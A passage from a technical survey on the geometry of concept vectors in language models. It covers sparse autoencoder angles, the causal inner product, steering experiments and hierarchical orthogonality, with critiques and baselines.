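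The angles between these vectors are more informative than their lengths, which designers often fix. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), for example, sets decoder vectors to length 1. Zhang and Wang report typical angles of 24 to 50 degrees between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, depending on the family of autoencoders. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng found that the cosine between the two vectors averaged about 0.8 for autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values for Llama-3.1-8B were substantially lower.

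If encoders were exact linear probes, an own-pair cosine of 0.8 would allow cosines of up to 0.6 between different features, and an own-pair cosine of 0.55 would allow cosines of up to 0.84. These figures are only a rough guide because encoders also use thresholds, but they suggest that trained autoencoders lie somewhere between the clean case and the extreme construction.

Zhang and Wang also found that decoder vectors are at 90 to 94 degrees to the mean activation. In the construction with λ = 3, the angle would be about 18 degrees. This difference is evidence against a large shared vector in the decoders, but it isn't conclusive, because the autoencoder's bias could have absorbed much of that vector.

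Zhang and Wang give an example of this disagreement from an autoencoder trained on the small model Pythia-160M, in which one latent responds to definite articles and another to possessives. The cosine between their encoder vectors is 0.21, while the cosine between their decoder vectors is 0.74. In the sample, the first latent was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector to the model's activations at places where neither latent was active, both raised the score of the same next word by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

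Zhang and Wang treat such latents as redundant because the latents change the activation in nearly the same way. That is reasonable for studying effects on the output, but the encoder vectors would be more relevant to a linguist asking whether the model distinguishes articles from possessives.

The two comparisons often agree. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the latents of two autoencoders and found that most matches with similar decoder vectors also had similar encoder vectors, though a smaller group did not. However, a latent can fail to detect a concept even when its decoder vector lies along the correct direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that this can happen when other latents outcompete it, so that it almost never switches on.

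*Shaped SAEs* (2026) constrains the latents more tightly by making them all share one learned linear map between their encoder and decoder vectors. A single matrix then accounts for the difference between the encoder angles and the decoder angles, much as a single matrix specifies an inner product.

### What a table of cosines supports

A table of cosines between representation vectors shows how far steering toward one concept also moves the activation along another concept's vector. A table for probe vectors shows how strongly their readouts correlate, but only if the activations have equal variance in every direction. Whether one concept disturbs the readout of another depends on the inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ between probe and representation vectors, which neither table contains. These need not be symmetric, so "cat" may disturb the readout of "happy" even if "happy" does not disturb the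 readout of "cat".

None of these tables establishes statistical independence. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that a readout can depend on a concept even when their vectors are perpendicular. For example, points spread evenly over a unit sphere have uncorrelated coordinates along two perpendicular axes, but if one coordinate is 0.9, the other cannot exceed 0.44 in size. Angle is also only loosely related to similarity of meaning. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosines and the similarity of the latents' written explanations, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

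The positions of feature vectors are not arbitrary. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that they contain structure that a list of features and their activations leaves out. Its main example is the weekdays, which lie on a circle in calendar order. Seven points arranged at random on a circle would be in order, in either direction, only one time in 360.

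The construction of Garg and colleagues does not conflict with this, because it shows only what a working readout permits, which may differ from what training produces. Prieto and colleagues explain the circle within superposition. They argue that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features whose correlations already have that structure. The circle would then reflect which days occur in similar texts, and the model need not use it to calculate with dates. Either way, we can predict the whole arrangement from the calendar in advance, so the arrangement is much better evidence than a single cosine of 0.6 between two concepts.

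## Orthogonality as a sign that concepts vary independently

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, so a right angle between them has no definite meaning without a justification for the inner product used. Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that makes causally separable concepts, such as language and gender, orthogonal. Their argument is about the last layer of a language model, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next word.

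### Word vectors and activations

At that layer the model has an activation h for the text so far and a vector u for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every token). The inner product ⟨h, u⟩ is the word's score, and the softmax function makes each word's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For two words this gives

ln(P("queen") / P("king")) = ⟨h, u("queen") − u("king")⟩

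Park and colleagues define a concept through counterfactual pairs, pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a direction b among the word vectors if the difference between the two words' vectors is a positive multiple of b for every pair. By the equation above, b is also a probe vector for the activation h. The larger ⟨b, h⟩ is, the more probability the model assigns to "queen" relative to "king" and to "woman" relative to "man".

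On the activation side, they look for a steering vector a. Adding it to h should raise the odds of one concept and leave the odds of every causally separable concept unchanged. Their Lemma 2.4 connects the two kinds of vector. For a concept i and any concept j that is causally separable from it,

⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ > 0  and  ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩ = 0

This is the familiar condition for a readout without interference, with a as the representation vector and b as the probe vector.

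### Why training leaves the inner product open

Suppose four words have the vectors "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (0, 1) and "reine" (1, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (0, 1), so they meet at a right angle. Replacing every word vector (p, q) with (p + q, q) and every activation (r, s) with (r, s − r) doesn't change the scores, because (p + q)r + q(s − r) = pr + qs, so the model makes the same predictions. But the language direction is now (1, 1), and its cosine with the gender direction is 0.71.

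The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it has the same value for both versions. Any invertible linear change to the word vectors also leaves the objective unchanged, as long as a matching change to the activations cancels it. Ordinary cosines between concept directions therefore depend partly on which coordinates training happened to produce.

### The causal inner product

Any inner product on the word vectors has the form bᵀMb′, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that it gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. Park and colleagues call the inner product causal if bᵢᵀMbⱼ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts i and j.

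If such an M exists, it also turns probe vectors into steering vectors. The vector Mbᵢ has an inner product of 0 with the direction of every concept separable from i, and a positive one with bᵢ, so it meets both conditions of the lemma. Suppose that d − 1 concepts are each separable from i, and that their directions form a basis together with bᵢ. The conditions then allow only one direction for aᵢ, the direction of Mbᵢ. This is the theorem that unifies the representations. After a change of coordinates that makes the causal inner product the ordinary one, each concept's probe vector and steering vector point in the same direction.

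To find M, Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. If someone draws a word uniformly at random and learns that it is French, this should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, the inner products of a random word vector with the steering vectors of two separable concepts must be uncorrelated. They then prove that if d mutually separable concepts form a basis, M is fixed except for d positive scale factors, one for each concept. Setting all the factors to 1 gives

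M = Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This amounts to whitening the vocabulary. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing the scale factors. The choice does not affect the right angles among the d basis concepts, but it can change the angles between other concepts.

In the example above, the altered word vectors have variances of 0.5 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25, so Σ⁻¹ has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The gender direction (1, 0) and the language direction (1, 1) are orthogonal again under the inner product defined by Σ⁻¹. The steering vector for gender is (4, −4). Its ordinary inner product with the language direction is 0, so adding it to the activation doesn't change the language. Adding the probe vector (1, 0) would have changed the language as well as the gender.

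The repair works because the four words cover all combinations of gender and language equally. If the vocabulary lacked "reine", the cosine between gender and language would be 0.5, even though the concepts themselves had not changed. Such gaps do occur. LLaMA-2, the model in the experiments below, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no vector for the whole word. One missing word hardly matters among 32,000 tokens, but a systematic pattern of missing words could skew the cosine.

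### More than d separable concepts

Suppose the nonzero directions b₁, …, bₘ are pairwise orthogonal under some positive definite M, and that c₁b₁ + … + cₘbₘ = 0. Taking the inner product with each bᵢ removes every other term and leaves cᵢ · bᵢᵀMbᵢ = 0. Because bᵢᵀMbᵢ is positive, cᵢ must be 0. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and there are at most d of them. So a model with more than d mutually separable concepts has no causal inner product.

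Exactly selective steering becomes impossible at the same number of concepts, and the proof does not require an inner product on the word vectors. If each of m mutually separable concepts has a steering vector that leaves all the others unchanged, the numbers ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩ form an m × m table. By Lemma 2.4, its diagonal entries are positive and all the others are 0, so the table has rank m. Its rank can be at most d, as with the matrix of readouts discussed earlier, so m cannot exceed d. With d + 1 mutually separable concepts, at least one has no steering vector that leaves all the others unchanged.

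In the triangle of directions from the first section, the vector (0.87, 0.5) raises concept 1 by 0.87 and leaves concept 2 unchanged, but it lowers concept 3 by 0.87. In general, a steering vector can change one concept without changing any other only if that concept's direction is not a weighted sum of the other concepts' directions.

The proof of the formula M = Σ⁻¹ requires d mutually separable concepts, and a causal inner product permits at most d. The theorem therefore applies only if the largest set of mutually separable concepts has exactly d members, which is 4,096 for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

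A model could represent a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions and still have a causal inner product, provided that no more than 4,096 of them were mutually separable. For example, eight languages give 28 bilingual contrasts, such as English-to-French. Each contrast is a difference between two of eight language vectors, so together the contrasts span at most seven dimensions. This is compatible with a causal inner product because contrasts that share a language are not separable and need not be orthogonal.

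No one knows whether any model exceeds the limit. Under the strict definition, exceeding it would be hard. Each of the 8.4 million pairs among 4,097 concepts would need four words that differ only in those two concepts, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens may be too small to supply them, even though one word can serve many pairs. The limit is a more serious concern when researchers extend the idea to properties of sentences or whole texts, because these can combine properties in far more ways than single words can.

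*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) reaches a similar count with a different argument, proving that a layer needs at least k dimensions if linear probes classify k concepts correctly in every possible combination. In a plane, for example, the probes for three yes-or-no concepts are three straight lines, which make at most seven regions, too few for the concepts' eight combinations. The bound assumes nothing about angles, so it holds even if the concepts are not orthogonal. However, it requires all combinations at once, whereas mutual separability requires only the four combinations of each pair. Fifteen yes-or-no concepts have 32,768 combinations, more than LLaMA-2 has tokens, so the bound for single words stays far below 4,096 dimensions.

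### When approximately orthogonal is enough

The right angles may only need to be approximate. The table shows how little the directions must deviate from right angles at d = 4,096. The middle column gives the Welch bound from earlier, which is a lower bound on the largest absolute cosine for any arrangement of directions under any inner product. The last column estimates the largest absolute cosine among randomly drawn directions.

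| Number of directions | Smallest possible largest cosine | Largest cosine among random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4,097 | at least 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| 8,192 | at least 0.011 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | at least 0.016 | 0.11 |

Having one more concept than dimensions forces an overlap of only 0.0002, and even a million directions force an overlap of less than 0.02. These overlaps are small enough to answer the counting argument.

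If small nonzero cosines count as orthogonal, orthogonality becomes weak evidence that concepts vary independently. Cosines between -0.05 and 0.05 correspond to angles between about 87 and 93 degrees, and 27 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically all meet at angles in this range. A researcher using this threshold would therefore wrongly conclude that the 27 directions represent independent concepts. The measurement is informative only if it shows something that chance does not produce, such as clearly larger cosines for pairs of concepts that are not separable.

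In steering, the acceptable overlap between concept directions depends on how much it changes the probabilities of other concepts. Moving the odds of a target concept from 1 in 100 to 100 to 1 raises its log-odds by 9.2. If another concept's direction has a cosine of 0.016 with the target's under the causal inner product, and its word pairs are equally far apart, its log-odds shift by 0.14, which turns an even chance into 54%. With a cosine of 0.11, an even chance becomes 73%. In a typical case, small overlaps are therefore harmless when steering a single concept, but they add up when steering several together.

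### The LLaMA-2 experiments

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, far fewer than the limit of 4,096. Most came from an existing set of word analogies and concerned grammar, such as verb to past tense or noun to plural. Four contrasted two languages, and one distinguished common words from rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and the researchers used the average difference within the pairs as the concept's direction.

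To test whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the rest and measured how well the omitted pair aligned with it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing-to-part, as in "bus" and "seats".

Under the inner product Σ⁻¹, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, with larger values inside groups such as the verb forms and the languages. The larger values are encouraging, but they partly follow from how the differences are computed. For example, "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepting" minus "accept" both subtract the vector for "accept". If the three word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the model had learned nothing about verbs. The near-zero values have the weakness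 described above, and Lee and colleagues point to later work in which even random concepts were nearly orthogonal.

Park and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the formula. Across the 32,000 tokens, the readouts for gender and English-to-French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb contrasts were correlated. This check adds less than it appears to, because when M = Σ⁻¹, the covariance of two readouts equals bᵢᵀΣ⁻¹bⱼ, the inner product they had already measured.

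The behavioral tests are stronger evidence, because chance alone would not produce their results. The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. The steering test used 15 openings after which "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the". Adding more and more of the gender vector Σ⁻¹b made "queen" the most likely word after "Long live the" and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same.

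The ordinary inner product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2. Σ⁻¹ improved on it by removing large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts, and by revealing the expected overlap between English-to-French and other contrasts involving French. In Gemma-2B, another open model, ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning, but cosines under the causal inner product Σ⁻¹ still did. This difference between the models is the best argument for choosing the inner product carefully.

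### Why ordinary angles sometimes work

If the training objective does not determine the inner product, it is surprising that ordinary cosines work in LLaMA-2. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps. Many solutions give the same predictions, but gradient descent reaches some more often than others. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, Jiang and colleagues show that it tends to align the word vectors' concept directions with those of the activations. This alignment makes unrelated concepts orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

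In their simulations, networks with enough dimensions learned nearly orthogonal directions whether or not the concepts were statistically dependent. Orthogonality in such a network would result from training and would not show that the concepts are independent.

Uselis and colleagues derive ordinary orthogonality from two requirements on linear probes. Probes trained on some combinations of concepts must work on all the others, and training on a different permitted selection of combinations must give exactly the same predictions. For yes-or-no concepts and probes trained by gradient descent, they prove that each concept must then add its own vector to the representation, one for yes and another for no, and that the difference between these two vectors must be orthogonal to the corresponding difference for every other concept.

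Existing image models only partly achieve orthogonality between concepts. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, Uselis and colleagues found average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same concept. Random directions in 768 dimensions, a common width for such models, would average about 0.03, but an untrained network of the same kind averaged 0.32. The appropriate chance level therefore depends on how the network transforms its inputs before training, and a comparison with independent random vectors can be too lenient or too strict.

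### Tests across languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the causal inner product to the 28 contrasts between pairs of eight European languages, plus three concepts unrelated to language, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they focus on the exceptions, which tended to reflect similarities between the languages.

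The exceptions are more informative than the main pattern, which would appear even if the eight languages had unrelated vectors. If those vectors were orthogonal and equally long, two contrasts that share a language would have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, and all other pairs would have a cosine of 0. This accounts for the near-zero values for 210 of the 378 pairs of contrasts. It doesn't explain why related languages lie closer together, or why the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French passages from Spanish ones, as Marinov and colleagues also found.

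English-to-French and German-to-Spanish are not causally separable under the original definition, because no word can be English and German at once. The theory therefore does not predict their near-orthogonality, though it may well be real. Steering by adding the language vectors shifted the odds between translated words in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

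*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the covariance helps predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another. The simplest method rotates one language's space to fit the other's. The causal version first whitens each space with the covariance of that language's word vectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening gave the better prediction in 50.3% of comparisons, about what chance would produce. As a control, Acharya and colleagues kept the amounts of variance in each covariance matrix but assigned them to random directions. This version gave the better prediction in 51.0% of comparisons, which was not significantly different from the result with the real covariance (p = 0.95).

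The result counts against using Σ for this purpose, but it is a poor test of whether separable concepts are orthogonal. Acharya and colleagues computed Σ separately for each language, without subtracting the mean, and added a constant to its diagonal, so their inner product differs from the original. Their method also divides by the square root of Σ, but the directions it transforms appear to have been measured in activations. To keep all scores the same, whitening must divide word vectors by that square root and multiply activations by it.

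Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better than they suggest. In most of the 17 models, concept directions measured in activations lay further toward the low-variance directions of Σ than random vectors did. In the four models where they tested word-vector differences, those differences leaned toward the high-variance directions. The formula a = Σ⁻¹b predicts such a contrast. If b has equal components along two axes with variances 100 and 1, the component of a along the first axis is 100 times smaller than the component along the second. Acharya and colleagues prefer the explanation that common grammatical patterns occupy the high-variance directions and leave the rest for meaning. Both explanations could be true.

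### Odds, probabilities and earlier layers

Even an exactly selective steering vector preserves only the odds between pairs of words, not their individual probabilities. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 60%, "mother" 10% and "friend" 30%. A vector that raises the score of "mother" by 3 and changes no other score leaves the odds of "father" against "friend" at two to one. But the probability of "mother" rises to 69%, and that of "friend" falls to 10%, although "friend" has nothing to do with the gender of a parent.

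Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, conclude that no single flat geometry is enough. Their method, dual steering, moves the activation in small steps and recalculates the covariance at each one, weighting every word by its current probability instead of equally, so the inner product changes with the text. In Gemma-3-4B, they steered verbs toward the third person after a sentence ending in "to build and". Adding the probe vector directly gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". They compared dual steering with adding the probe or a difference of mean activations, but not with adding the fixed vector Σ⁻¹b, so how much it improves on the original causal method is unknown.

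Side effects also appear with directions learned from activations. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested steering with sparse autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M. Each intervention raised its target concept, but many also significantly affected concepts that should have stayed the same. Making the concepts more strongly correlated in the training data hardly changed the pattern, so this correlation is unlikely to be the main cause.

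All the theorems about the causal inner product depend on the equation that turns activations and word vectors into probabilities. Lee and colleagues stress that this equation holds only for the last layer. An earlier activation passes through more nonlinear layers before the model combines the result with word vectors, so the covariance of the vocabulary has no proven role there. This seriously limits the theorems in practice, because steering for properties such as sentiment tends to work best in the middle layers.

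## Right angles as a sign of hierarchy

"Animal" and "mammal" are not causally separable, because nothing can be a mammal without being an animal, so the previous section's theory doesn't predict the angle between them. Park and colleagues make a prediction for such pairs in their 2025 paper. They again work at the last layer and whiten the word vectors, which turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one.

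Park and colleagues identify an attribute with the set of words that have it, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" if every mammal word is also an animal word. Adding a vector p for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely without favoring "dog" over "cat" or mammals over birds. Adding p raises each word's score by the inner product of p with the word's vector. If this product were larger for "dog" than for "cat", the odds would shift toward "dog". All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with p, and all other words must share a lower value. Choosing a suitable origin sets this lower value to 0. They then scale p so that the value for animal words is ⟨p, p⟩, the squared length of p.

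### The condition behind the right angle

Let c be the corresponding vector for "mammal". The main theorem is that p is orthogonal to c − p. The difference c − p moves probability from other animals to mammals, and p must leave that contrast alone, so the causal inner product puts the two at a right angle. Written out, the condition is

⟨c − p, p⟩ = ⟨c, p⟩ − ⟨p, p⟩ = 0

The child's vector c only has to extend as far along the parent's direction as the parent's vector p does. If p is (2, 0), then (2, 1.5) and (2, −40) both satisfy the condition. The parent and child vectors are not orthogonal. For example, the cosine between (2, 0) and (2, 1.5) is 0.8. By Pythagoras' theorem, the child's vector is also longer than the parent's. This difference in length is the only sign of which concept includes the other, because an inner product is the same in either order.

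The theorem implies that the "animal" vector and the difference "animal" minus "plant" are both orthogonal to "bird" minus "mammal". Park and colleagues represent a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, by the polytope whose corners are the categories' vectors. They prove that if the model can produce every possible probability distribution over k mutually exclusive categories, the polytope is a simplex, the k-cornered counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron.

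Gemma-2B, with 2,048 dimensions, can have exact vectors of this kind for at most 2,048 categories that have no words in common. A word from one such category has an inner product of 0 with the vectors of all the others, so the vectors are linearly independent by the same argument as for mutually separable concepts. The model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens could form far more categories than that. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy the theory only approximately, with the words of each category scattered around their common value.

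### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones. Park and colleagues expanded each set to include the words of all the sets below it, then kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. The noun tests gave largely similar results in a second model, LLaMA-3-8B.

Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from the average of its whitened word vectors, adjusting the direction to reduce the spread of the words' projections. When they fitted a vector to 70% of a concept's words, the projections of the remaining 30% were about as long as the theory predicts, while those of random words were near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the projections of the held-out words fell to near 0 too. This is good evidence that the words in a WordNet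 category share a direction.

The cosine between p and c − p was close to 0 across the hierarchy. It was far from 0 when a randomly chosen concept replaced the parent, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that high dimensionality alone does not produce the right angles. However, subtraction automatically makes this baseline negative. If c and p are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine is −0.71. The comparison therefore shows only that a child's vector overlaps more with its parent's vector than with an unrelated concept's vector. The right angles also disappeared when Park and colleagues only subtracted the mean instead of whitening the vectors.

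In a steering calculation, the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06, so it favored neither group overall. But the standard deviation across the reptile-mammal pairs was 1.2, so the odds changed by a factor of three or more for many pairs. These changes are inner products with word vectors and do not depend on the text, so they are another measurement of the geometry and do not show how the model writes.

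### How much the shared words build in

Every mammal word is also an animal word, so both estimates use the mammal word vectors. Park and colleagues give an example with a meaningless parent category ("dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond") and a child category made up of the first three words. Suppose the six word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The parent's average, p, is 1/6 along each of six axes, so its squared length is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6. The child's average, c, is 1/3 along three of those axes, so its inner product with p is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/6. Because these values are equal, p and c − p are exactly orthogonal. Park and colleagues got the same result with shuffled word vectors in Gemma when they used complete word lists.

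Park and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 70% of each concept's words, drawn separately for parent and child. The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, but the shuffled ones did not, and they mention a cosine of −0.2 for these. Sampling this way reduces the overlap but does not remove it, because on average 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. The table gives the cosines to expect from simple averages if all word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, which would make the categories meaningless.

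| Size of the parent's list relative to the child's | Complete lists | 70% of each list, drawn separately | No words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| 4 times | 0 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| 10 times | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

The 70% test thus has to distinguish 0 from roughly −0.2, and the real vectors pass it, but an arbitrary subset of words can pass it too. Suppose a parent has 500 words whose vectors share a component just large enough to give any two of them a cosine of 0.05, and the child consists of the 250 words that come first in the alphabet. The expected cosine is then −0.05 instead of −0.24. The real vectors' result therefore supports the claim that animal words share a component and that mammal words have their full share of it, but it does not show that the model treats mammals as a category. Arbitrary subsets of real categories would be a better control,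 preferably with no words in common between the two estimates.

### Random categories and whitening

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on word lists that should not form a hierarchy. One set had five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Another had emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. Both produced plots like those for animals, and so did the animal words with random, untrained word vectors. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the findings are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

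They also explain why whitening could produce the pattern. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. Any consistent scheme of categories and subcategories then satisfies the theorem, whatever the words mean, for the same reason as in the six-word example.

Gemma-2B does not meet this condition because it has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that its whitened vectors will still be almost orthogonal, with typical cosines of about 1/√2,048, or 0.022. This is right for the average pair. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, their root mean square cosine equals the Welch lower bound, which is also 0.022 here. But 500 animal words form only about 125,000 of the vocabulary's 33 billion pairs, so they could all have cosines of 0.3 with one another and hardly change the average. Whitening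 therefore does not explain why the "animal" vector picks out animal words left out of its fitting.

The emotion example is weaker than it looks. In the plot, joy words lay around zero along the sadness axis, where Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to be negative. Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the plot contained no estimate of a joy vector. The same word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy. The cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from the zero of a right angle. Park also conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and that shared words alone can produce orthogonality. The objection therefore holds against the results from complete word lists, but it does not explain the difference between real and shuffled vectors in the 70% test.

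The polytopes are weaker evidence than the right angles. Any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost always form one. The nonsense categories formed simplices too. The prediction that each category's words gather at their own corner is more demanding, and Park notes that in practice the words are slightly dispersed.

### Deriving the pattern from word co-occurrence

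The shared component of animal words could come from the contexts they appear in. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often in Wikipedia, after correcting for how common each word is. The average association fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree, dropping by about 71% at each step.

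Word2vec learns word embeddings from neighboring words, and the inner products of its vectors approximate this table of associations. Nava and Wyart worked out the main directions of variation for a tree in which every word above the bottom level has two branches and the association between two words depends only on their distance in the tree. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged, so each main direction either depends only on a word's level in the tree or separates the two branches below one word. Splits higher in the tree account for more variation, so the split between animals and plants comes before the one between birds and fish.

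The test of this prediction used 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. In both word2vec and Gemma-2B's word vectors, the main directions matched the theory much better than when the vectors were randomly reassigned to words. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than chance.

Nava and Wyart then repeated the 70% test of Park and colleagues on artificial vectors, which they built from only the WordNet tree and the fitted curve. The cosine between p and c − p was again close to 0, but not exactly. When they replaced each parent with a random concept, the cosine moved well away from 0. This baseline adds little, because the cosine would shift for any child that shares words with its parent. The more useful control, in their appendix, shuffles the vectors themselves, which also moved the cosine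 away from 0.

Under the fitted curve, the angle is close to 90° when p and c are averages over categories, but not when they are the vectors for the category names. Two words one step apart, such as "animal" and "bird", have a cosine of 0.29. Using their individual vectors as p and c gives a cosine of −0.60 between p and c − p. In a tree of "organism", "animal", "plant" and two kinds of each, averaging over all the words under "organism" and under "animal" brings that cosine to −0.02.

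Nava and Wyart agree with Golechha and colleagues that the right angles need not reflect a mechanism for representing hierarchy, but they disagree about whether the geometry is informative. Nava and Wyart call it "real and robust" because it disappears when they reassign the vectors and because its order from broad to fine splits follows from how people use words. Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening and high dimensionality are enough to produce the geometry, so even an untrained model should show it. Both can be right about different measurements, since complete word lists give right angles whether or not the vectors are learned, while the order of the splits requires learned vectors.

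Nava and Wyart go further and write that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments support the weaker claim that word statistics are sufficient to produce the organization. A model that learned those statistics might still use the resulting geometry to reason about categories.

### Inclusion among mathematical structures

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because its definitions determine which concept includes which. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, arranged structures such as groups, rings and metric spaces in a graph of these inclusions. A separate model wrote up to 90 short texts about each structure. Gangloff recorded the activation at the last token of each text, averaged the activations for each concept,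 and subtracted the average over all concepts. The experiments on inclusion used four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and covered 97 structures and 520 pairs of a structure and an ancestor, meaning a structure that includes it.

For each pair, Gangloff divided the score of one structure's texts on the other's concept vector by the score of the other's own texts. A ratio of 1 for every ancestor would correspond to the right angle of Park and colleagues. The mean ratio was 0.72 to 0.85 for direct parents and 0.52 to 0.59 for ancestors two steps away. Scores also separated parents from unrelated structures well, with an AUC of about 0.90. (An AUC is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.)

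But unrelated structures are usually further apart in the graph than parents and children. When Gangloff compared ancestor pairs with unrelated pairs the same distance apart, the AUC at layer 16 fell to between 0.50 and 0.55, and every interval included chance. The concept vectors reflected how close two structures are, but Gangloff found no reliable sign that they reflected whether one includes the other.

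This null result doesn't cover parents and grandparents, because the comparison starts at a distance of three steps. It also doesn't rule out a modest effect in the smallest DeepSeek model, whose AUC of 0.55 has a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.66. In that model, ancestors had higher average ratios than unrelated structures, for example 0.34 against 0.22 at four steps.

Gangloff also tested whether a text about a structure scores higher on its ancestor than a text about the ancestor scores on the structure. This was true for 54% to 59% of pairs, again consistent with chance. The two scores are ratios with the same inner product in the numerator and different denominators. When that product is positive, the result depends only on which structure scores lower on its own texts, or roughly, which vector is shorter. As in the theorem of Park and colleagues, the direction of inclusion could appear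 only in the vectors' lengths.

The estimator of Park and colleagues did no better. On 32 of the structures and 120 ancestor pairs, the cosine between p and c − p was −0.67 to −0.68 for parents, where the theory requires 0, and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. If the vectors have equal length, the cosine between p and c is about 0.1 for parent and child and 0.02 for unrelated concepts. The parent and child had separate texts, so shared samples could not create a right angle. However, each concept had at most 90 texts, so the estimated vectors were noisy. Noise lengthens an estimated vector without increasing its overlap with a vector from other texts, which pulls the cosine between p and c − p toward −0.71 even if the underlying vectors satisfy the theorem. The ratios for direct parents, which correct for this noise, came much closer to their target.

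### A baseline that uses only words

Gangloff repeated the measurements with vectors built from word counts, giving more weight to words frequent in one text and rare in the others. These vectors identified the texts about a concept with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for activations at the last token. They showed the same decline with distance in the graph and the same chance-level results for inclusion. After Gangloff removed what the word counts could predict, the activation-based ratios no longer fell with distance. The distances recovered from concept vectors are therefore not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the texts' vocabulary, though it may well do so.

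Concept vectors, which Gangloff calls reading vectors, were also nearly orthogonal to writing vectors, the directions that most strongly raise the score of each concept's name. For mathematical concepts with one-token names, the median cosine between the two was 0.01 to 0.02, about the size expected for unrelated directions. For emotions it averaged 0.06 to 0.09. Adding an emotion's concept vector typically made its name one of the 60 tokens whose probability rose most. When the vectors for technical mathematical concepts were added, their names ranked in the thousands or tens of thousands. In the construction of Garg and colleagues, too, two vectors for the same concept can be almost orthogonal.

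### When the vector misses what the model represents

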